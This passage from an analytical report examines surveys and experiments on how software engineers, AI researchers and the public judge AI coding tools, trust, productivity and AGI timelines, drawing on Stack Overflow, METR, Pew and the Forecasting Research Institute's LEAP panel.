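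The engineers who objected were less prominent. One, who writes as a "recovering investment banker and developing engineer", published *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* on February 12, 2026. It accepts that progress is real but says that industry insiders exaggerate it because they profit from the excitement, and that Shumer relies on selected anecdotes instead of rigorous evidence. In a May discussion of *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the commenter Insanity wondered how much of the November "inflection point" was marketing, since the latest models still struggled when the commenter tried to build a game with them. Another commenter, tptacek, replied that security researchers had seen a big change that spring. These are brief remarks by people writing under pseudonyms, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since.

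Better-known engineers mostly praise the tools without using the word AGI. Willison admits to getting carried away over the holidays. He had an agent write a JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, and it worked, but he later described it as buggy, slow and insecure and said that nobody needed it. On January 4, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called AI the most exciting thing people had made computers do since connecting them to the internet (quoted in Thompson, 2026, *The Memo*). A person could say the same about a powerful tool with no general intelligence.

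Engineers who have stopped writing code by hand also don't necessarily think the agent can do their job. Nolan reports that Spotify's best developers had written no code since December, according to the company's co-chief executive, and that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had written none for more than two months. The developers in her article say they now decide what to build and direct the agents that build it. The veteran engineer Steve Yegge believes the tools make an engineer ten times as productive, but warns that building with AI "takes a lot of human energy" and is exhausting developers.

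### How many engineers hold the view

Two surveys and one informal poll come closest to measuring software engineers' belief that language models are generally intelligent, but none measures it properly. The most recent is *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which the software company Notion ran with the investment firm Amplify Partners and the web-hosting company Vercel. People often cite the other survey, by Clutch, a marketplace for finding business services (Tao, 2025, *More than half of developers say ‘LLMs can code better than humans’*). The informal poll appears on a page run by the research firm Gartner.

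| Source | When | Who answered | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notion and partners | May 16–June 15, 2026 | 1,053 people building with AI | Within five years, a lab declares AGI | 67% agree, 14% disagree, 19% unsure |
| Notion and partners | May 16–June 15, 2026 | The same people | Software engineering is "a solved problem" | 32% agree, 50% disagree, 18% unsure |
| Clutch | Published August 2025 | 800 senior developers and engineering managers | LLMs can already code better than most humans | 53% agree |
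| Gartner | Not stated | Not stated | The "AGI line" is already behind us | 18% already passed, 45% almost, 27% no, 11% other answers |

Notion's question about AGI concerns what a company will announce, so a cynic who expects a lab to declare AGI as marketing would agree with it, and so would someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2020. The statement that software engineering is solved concerns the present, and half of the respondents reject it even though 88% say they are much more productive than before. But it doesn't measure belief in AGI either. Shambaugh thinks AGI is here but still has to steer and check his agent, so he could reasonably disagree that software engineering is solved.

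The respondents weren't all engineers, despite the survey's title. Founders and chief technology officers were the largest group at 23%, followed by AI engineers at 19%. Product managers made up 9%. People who build AI products have probably seen more of what the tools can do than the average programmer has, and many of them also have a financial interest in the answer.

*Half of developers say AI can code better than most people* (Hill, 2025) reported the Clutch result on August 13, 2025, three months before the improvement in coding agents. The result is therefore dated evidence about current models. The respondents worked in North America, according to Intelligent CIO North America. If Clutch repeated the survey now, the 53% would very likely be higher.

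Even a much higher figure would not show that developers think LLMs are generally intelligent. Most people can't program at all, so even a first-year computer science student could code better than most of them. The comparison also covers only one skill, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than most people without being generally intelligent. In the same survey, reported in BetaNews' *More than half of developers think AI codes better than humans*, 80% of respondents called AI an enabler and not a threat, and 42% described their feelings about it as positive, which suggests that they saw it mainly as a useful tool.

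The Gartner poll includes the answer that AGI is already here, but its figures are almost useless as a measure of engineers' opinion. The page doesn't include the poll's date, the number of respondents or any description of them. The 107 participants it lists belong to a different poll, on whether organizations use AI to generate code. Another poll on the same site, *Has GenAI changed your software developers’ output?*, had 82. If the AGI poll was about that size, the 18% amounts to fewer than 20 people. They may not have been engineers either, since that other poll's question about "your software developers" is meant for managers.

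The answer options are also a problem. The 18% chose a statement that AI has passed the line "but we keep redefining it", which combines a belief about AI with a complaint about the debate. To say no, people had to agree that AGI must be autonomous, embodied or conscious. A programmer who thinks the models are too unreliable to count had no suitable answer and may have chosen "almost", the most popular option.

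JetBrains, which makes programming tools, is better placed to ask. Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 24,534 developers and weighted their answers by region, employment and programming language, among other factors. The company acknowledges that its own customers may have been more likely to respond. The questionnaire covered predictions about AGI, but JetBrains finished collecting answers in June 2025, before the agents improved. From May to July 2026, JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and asked how much of their code agents had written in the previous month. It concludes that manual coding is disappearing quickly, although not everyone has moved to agents. That finding is about how developers work, and programmers such as Willison and Yegge rely heavily on agents without calling them AGI in the statements quoted here.

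## How far do software engineers trust the AI tools they use?

Most programmers who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trust AI on some condition, usually that they can check its work. The survey ran for seven weeks from June 23 and received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. A question about how much respondents trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow received 14,304 answers (Stack Overflow, 2026).

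| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 1% |

About 81% of respondents attached a condition to their trust, and only 7% would rely on AI for important decisions. The split among the conditional answers is less certain because respondents could pick only one. One answer concerns how easily a person can check the output, and two others concern how much is at stake, so a programmer who uses AI only for minor jobs and checks all the output had two suitable answers.

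The most popular answer is close to calibrated trust, since it means relying on AI where a check would catch its mistakes. This trust is limited, because a programmer who accepts an agent's code only after the tests pass is relying on the tests as much as on the agent.

According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of respondents had a favorable attitude toward using AI tools at work and 22% had an unfavorable one. Four in five used AI for at least an hour a day, and 71% of daily users had a favorable attitude. The higher share among daily users doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, because programmers who dislike it probably use it less when they have the choice.

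These figures come from an opt-in sample, and fewer than half of the survey's respondents answered the trust question. The questionnaire had 103 questions, and people who skipped this one or gave up before reaching it may have different opinions from those who answered.

### Did trust really rise from 31% to 87%?

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output. It calls this "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the two figures aren't comparable because the company asked a different question in 2025.

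In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers how far they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. AlgeriaTech's *The paradox defining the 2026 developer* reports that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. The 2026 question doesn't mention accuracy, and its answers describe when a person would rely on AI. Stack Overflow reached 87% by adding up every answer except "I do not trust it for most work tasks" and "not sure", so the total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work.

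Suppose a programmer thinks her coding agent gets one in three difficult functions wrong, and that her tests catch nearly all of the errors. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, she might well have said that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In the 2026 survey, she would probably have said that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. Stack Overflow would have counted her as a skeptic in 2025 and as trusting in 2026, although neither she nor her agent had changed.

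The 31% is also doubtful. It doesn't match the 33% for 2025, or the 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* (2025) does give a figure of 31%, but for the share of developers who *distrusted* AI output in 2024. Stack Overflow may have reported the wrong number or used a subgroup without identifying it.

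The evidence for the earlier fall in trust looks stronger. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who trust the accuracy of AI tools dropped from 40% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while the share who distrust it rose from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the company added a neutral answer to the 2025 question. That could have drawn people away from "trust", but it would also have drawn them away from "distrust", so it can't explain the 15-point rise in distrust. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools grew from 62% to 79%.

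The 2025 survey also offers a likely reason. The most common frustration, chosen by 45% of respondents, was AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. Nearly right answers can take longer to deal with than plainly wrong ones because they can pass a quick look and cause trouble later.

For 2026, Stack Overflow's question about attitudes toward the tools is a better guide than its trust question, because it has been asked in a similar way each year. In 2024, 72% of respondents were favorable and 6% unfavorable. The figures were 60% and 20% in 2025, and 62% and 22% in 2026. Opinion hardly changed in the last year, which is hard to reconcile with trust almost tripling. Trust may still have risen somewhat, since coding agents became much more dependable in late 2025, but nobody can tell from these surveys by how much.

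Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in how far people trust AI. It sells companies a knowledge base for their AI systems and licenses its archive of programming answers to AI developers, promising that the data will improve "AI performance and trust". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that AI in software development is widely used but "not yet widely trusted". Stack Overflow benefits if customers believe this, because it sells human-checked answers, but it also benefits if they keep adopting AI. These interests don't change how respondents answered the survey, but they are reasons to read the answer options before the headline.

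### What other surveys found

Developers look less enthusiastic when asked about AI in general. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) collected 5,463 responses between July 5 and September 5, 2026, and measured overall opinion of AI on a nine-point scale. Miranda Heath of the Software Stewardship Lab, who wrote the survey's overview, gives the result as 49% positive and 42% negative, but the counts published beside it work out to 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral.

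On either version, developers were less favorable than in Stack Overflow's survey that summer. The surveys had different samples and asked different questions. Stack Overflow asked about AI tools in a person's own work, while an overall opinion of AI can include its effects on jobs, schools or the climate. Heath's description of views as "heavily polarised" is a little strong, because fewer than one respondent in ten chose either end of the scale, although twice as many chose "100% negative" as "100% positive".

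Devographics also runs a survey of web developers about AI tools. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarizes the 2026 results, from 7,258 respondents. On average, respondents estimated that AI generated 56% of their code, up from 28% a year earlier, and those who relied on it most tended to have fewer years of experience. Their biggest complaint was hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Askayo thinks this is especially troublesome because a model's wrong answers sound as confident as its correct ones.

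The highest figures for use come from The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, which surveyed its readers in January and February 2026 and offered them a detailed report in return. Nearly 1,000 replied. Corsummit reports that 95% used AI tools at least weekly, 75% used them for at least half of their work, and 56% used them for 70% or more. Newsletter readers who will spend 15 minutes on a form to get a report on AI tools are probably keener on those tools than most programmers.

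Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, surveyed more than 1,100 developers starting in October 2025. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* concludes that developers produce code faster but without the large productivity gains many expected, because checking the code now slows them down. Sonar has a commercial interest in this finding, but better evidence from other sources also suggests it.

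### Are engineers right about how much AI helps them?

These surveys record what developers think, and developers can be wrong about their own work. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this directly in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

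Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. Otherwise, programmers might have used AI only for the easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it is. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and logged their time. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

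METR defined the effect of AI as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one, so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. The raw averages made AI look even worse than the final result did, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. METR used the programmers' forecasts to correct for that. The forecasts and the result for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI were as follows.

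| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. With so few people the measurement is imprecise, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% speedup they reported.

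Tasks they expected to be long tended to take longer, with or without AI, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

Screen recordings suggest that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI-written code. METR also found evidence that AI helped least on the tasks people already knew best. It is less clear why working with AI felt faster. Some programmers said it took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but METR rated the evidence on this as inconclusive.

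These programmers judged the output critically, rejecting more than half of it on projects with strict standards, but they misjudged how much time asking, reading and rejecting took in total. A developer can therefore answer Stack Overflow's question about trust sensibly and still be badly wrong about productivity.

The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. It covered 16 people on projects where AI could help least, and METR said its results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Scott Shambaugh's repair of matplotlib depended on code he didn't know well. The trial also used models from before coding agents became dependable. It still gives reason to distrust self-reports, since the gap between felt and measured speed was almost 40 percentage points.

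### What METR has found since

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but the returning group's estimate moved from a clear slowdown in the first trial to a probable speedup.

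METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they feared being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks, and some of the people, that AI helped most. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, probably made the problem worse. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

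Turning down paid work to avoid coding by hand is stronger evidence of enthusiasm than a favorable survey answer. It doesn't prove that the tools make developers faster, since the programmers in the first trial also liked the tools that were slowing them down. In February, METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but couldn't establish from the experiment by how much.

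METR (2026) then surveyed people more carefully, asking 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, about speed and value separately. The survey ran from February to April 2026. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the dashboard isn't important. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

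Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know the 2025 trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The survey and the trial covered different people in different jobs, so both could be right, but respondents' memories are weak evidence of how much AI helped them.

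METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which no one had to give up AI. METR gave everyone eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It does show that what a programmer learned about AI assistance in February 2026 could be badly out of date by November.

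The largest effect METR has reported is for a whole company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance tentatively accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's engineers have the strongest models and know them unusually well, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps an ordinary software team, but it makes it very hard to believe that current tools slow engineers down in general.

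*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites automatic work records from the company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The records show that by May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer may therefore be right that AI makes him faster while his team gains much less, because other people do the extra checking and repairs.

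### What engineers keep for themselves

Developers use AI most for writing code and much less for running the systems their customers depend on. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy new code to the live version of a product ("production") or to operate or troubleshoot that version.

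The 20% reflects more than distrust, since many programmers leave deployment to another team and some employers don't let AI tools touch live systems. Still, the pattern matches the answers to the trust question. A programmer can test an agent's new function before anyone else sees it and discard it if it fails. But a bad command on a live system may delete customers' data before anyone notices, and tests run beforehand won't always predict this.

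In 2025, 75% of developers said they would still ask another person when they didn't trust an AI's answer. In 2026, 72% named the people they work with as a place to look for specific answers, ahead of the code itself (63%) and the documentation (60%). Developers may turn to colleagues for reasons that have little to do with the models' intelligence. A colleague may know why the company built a system in an odd way, and the model can't find the reason if nobody wrote it down.

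None of this shows whether engineers think the models are generally intelligent, because Stack Overflow asked about reliance, not capability. Shambaugh believes that AGI has arrived and still checks his agent's work. An engineer who thinks the models are only elaborate text predictors could let one deploy code to a small website every day if mistakes take ten seconds to undo.

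## What do AI researchers think, and how does the public answer the same questions?

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than other Americans, but both groups worry more about too little regulation than too much. The fullest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people whose work or research concerns AI, and asked both groups many of the same questions.

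| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
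| Highly concerned that AI will mean less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

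The widest gap is over personal benefit, and both groups may be right, since AI researchers have good jobs because of AI while call-center workers may lose theirs. Part of the gap is uncertainty, as a third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them. The disagreement over AI's effect on the country is harder to explain because both groups were predicting the same thing, although they may differ on what counts as a positive effect.

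Experts and the public agreed more about particular occupations than about jobs in general. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers over the next 20 years, and about half or more of each expected fewer journalists, factory workers and software engineers. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%), perhaps because they had more confidence in driverless trucks. The public was more likely to expect fewer musicians, teachers and doctors, though less than half of either group expected this. Job forecasts depend on more than beliefs about AI's abilities, since employers may keep people for other reasons. But these answers don't fit the idea that the public simply thinks less of AI's abilities than experts do.

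Experts' optimism doesn't seem to come from trust in AI's outputs either. Experts were slightly more likely than the public to be highly concerned about inaccurate information, and 55% of each group was highly concerned about biased decisions. Only about one in ten people in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

The groups also largely agreed about regulation. According to Communications of the ACM, 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew interviewed 30 of the experts. One who worked at a university said of congressional hearings on AI that "they don't understand it at all". Another, at a private company, doubted that responsibility mattered much when companies decide how quickly to release something.

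Experts also disagreed with each other. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The gap was smaller among the public (22% of men and 12% of women), so female experts were still more hopeful than men in the general public.

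Pew found its experts through conference programs, so they don't represent the people who build the models. The survey also predates dependable coding agents by more than a year. Pew questioned the public in August 2024 and the experts from mid-August through the end of that October. The public's level of concern has hardly changed since then, but the experts' may have.

### Later surveys of researchers

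A University College London team got a similar result from a larger, international group. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether public debate and companies' priorities reflected researchers' views. Of the 4,260 researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models.

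*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller survey from 2025 of 76 academics and industry staff who work on AI and 212 members of the public. Among the AI practitioners, 46% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favorable view of the longer term. Both figures are well below Pew's 56% and 17%, but in each survey the specialists were about 3.3 times as likely as the public to be hopeful.

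The gap between researchers and the public in this survey is more reliable than the exact percentages for either group. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for finding respondents. Most respondents were European, and over half were millennials. About 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers showed no statistically significant difference from everyone else's. With only about 64 such people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason to doubt that working in technology is enough to make someone enthusiastic about AI.

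Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. That total combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many favored stopping. Americans told CBS News in September that they wanted to slow AI but not stop it, so researchers and the public may now be fairly close on this question.

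A person can think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, as most researchers did in 2024, and still want to slow it down to allow more time to make it safe. That seems to be the position of many people inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Since the signers volunteered, the statement doesn't show what share of AI workers agrees with it.

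### Do researchers expect language models to become generally intelligent?

In early 2025, about three-quarters of respondents to a survey of AI researchers thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included the survey in a report on the future of the field (AAAI (2025)). According to *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform*, 475 people took part; 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

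The report also explains why a researcher might have had such doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning after training, and the lack of a humanlike memory of past events. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, identified these weaknesses. Planning has since improved a great deal, as the length of the tasks that agents now complete shows. Even some people who say AGI has arrived concede that continual learning is still a weakness.

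One ambiguity in the survey question is what counts as a current approach. In early 2025, "scaling up" could have meant building larger models with more data, or it could have included more training with verifiable rewards, which developers were already using. If it meant only larger models, the progress in coding agents since then doesn't show that the doubters were wrong, because much of it came from verifiable rewards and better harnesses. If it included everything developers were already doing, the doubters' position looks weaker now than it did then.

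The question is also ambiguous because it left out new methods. A researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who expected never to see it. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers thought AGI was far away.

Academics may also differ from people in industry because of the careers they chose. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If so, a mostly academic survey would be too doubtful to represent the whole field, and a survey of company staff would be too confident. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt explained the companies' claims less charitably, saying they had made big investments that "have to pay off". His explanation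 concerns what companies say in public, so both could be true.

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people also depend heavily on wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, but they are 69 years apart.

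The forecasts also change quickly. The date when machines were expected to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar survey about a year later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The same review warns that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be over-represented among those surveyed. Other samples lean toward concern. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people at a 2026 meeting about existential risk, and its readers pointed out that such a group selects for high concern about AI and probably, to a lesser extent, for early AGI dates.

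*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts thought superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive as soon as 2027. They reasoned that AI is speeding up AI research, which could create a runaway loop. News reports like this show that some specialists have changed their minds, but reporters choose whom to quote, so readers can't tell from them what the typical researcher believes.

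### A panel that makes dated forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better evidence about beliefs about AI capabilities, because experts and the public make forecasts that people can later check. Every month, panelists estimate probabilities, dates or quantities and give written reasons. The institute compares each group's median forecast.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments about world events, and 1,400 members of the public. More than a third of the experts work on policy, so LEAP's "median expert" is not the median AI researcher. This may matter less than it seems, because when the institute compared the four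 kinds of expert on its early forecasts, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

Unlike Pew's, LEAP's public sample consists mostly of engaged participants in earlier research. The Forecasting Research Institute weighted the sample to match the US population, but these participants may still be more interested in technology than other Americans. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The expert figures were close, at 57.5% for LEAP and 56% for Pew. Differences in the questionnaires may explain some of the gap between the two public results, but LEAP probably understates how far apart experts and ordinary Americans are.

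Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, with 69.8% expecting a positive effect. Most of them presumably don't make their living from AI, so this is some evidence that optimism doesn't come only from working in the field. Among experts, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. But about two-thirds of each group expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

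The public usually expects AI to progress more slowly than experts do. In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expected 12%. Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. People who expect slower adoption may doubt AI's abilities, or they may think employers and passengers will be slow to accept it.

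#### The scenario question

One question in the first round drew justified criticism. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected much less progress had no lower option. A member of the institute's team replied that "best matching" was meant to cover slower outcomes too, which is reasonable, but calling that much progress slow could still have influenced the answers.

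The institute also misreported the result. Its launch post said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the question had not asked this. Suppose a panelist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 30%, though she sees no chance that the majority will choose rapid. Another panelist's average forecast is also 30%, but he thinks there is a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will call them rapid, and that otherwise nobody will.

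In December 2025 the institute corrected the wording of its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of dates and measured quantities, though wording can distort those too. In research the institute published in 2023, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and included examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

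#### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that the panel eventually agrees AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of agreement by 2050. This is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

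The definition also required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Scott Shambaugh's coding agent, which convinced him that AGI had arrived, wouldn't come close to meeting it. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 and an engineer who says it is already here could agree about everything today's models can do.

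Experts raised their expectations for AI slightly between the first round and the eighth. The institute's ten-point scale of a technology's importance puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

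### Whose forecasts were nearest?

The easiest LEAP forecasts to check are about time horizons, the length of task a model can manage. METR measures them by giving the same software tasks to people and to AI models. According to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It defined each task's length as the typical time taken by the people who succeeded. The models had no time limit and failed only if they submitted a wrong answer.

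METR then fits a curve to each model's results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple form of it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon is h. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

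The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much larger. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The ratio of about 14 implies that b is only about 0.5, so the model's chance of success fell slowly as tasks got longer, but it also failed at a fair number of short ones. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about this data, one reader argued that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates, because they were growing much faster than in the past. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised, since few people would delegate a task that the agent fails half the time.

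In LEAP's eighth round, participants forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year in which a model would reach eight hours. For the second question, each group's forecast is the date by which its median member saw a 50% chance of a model reaching eight hours.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Eight hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
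| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened on April 20, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to double or a little more by December. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the record had doubled in under three weeks.

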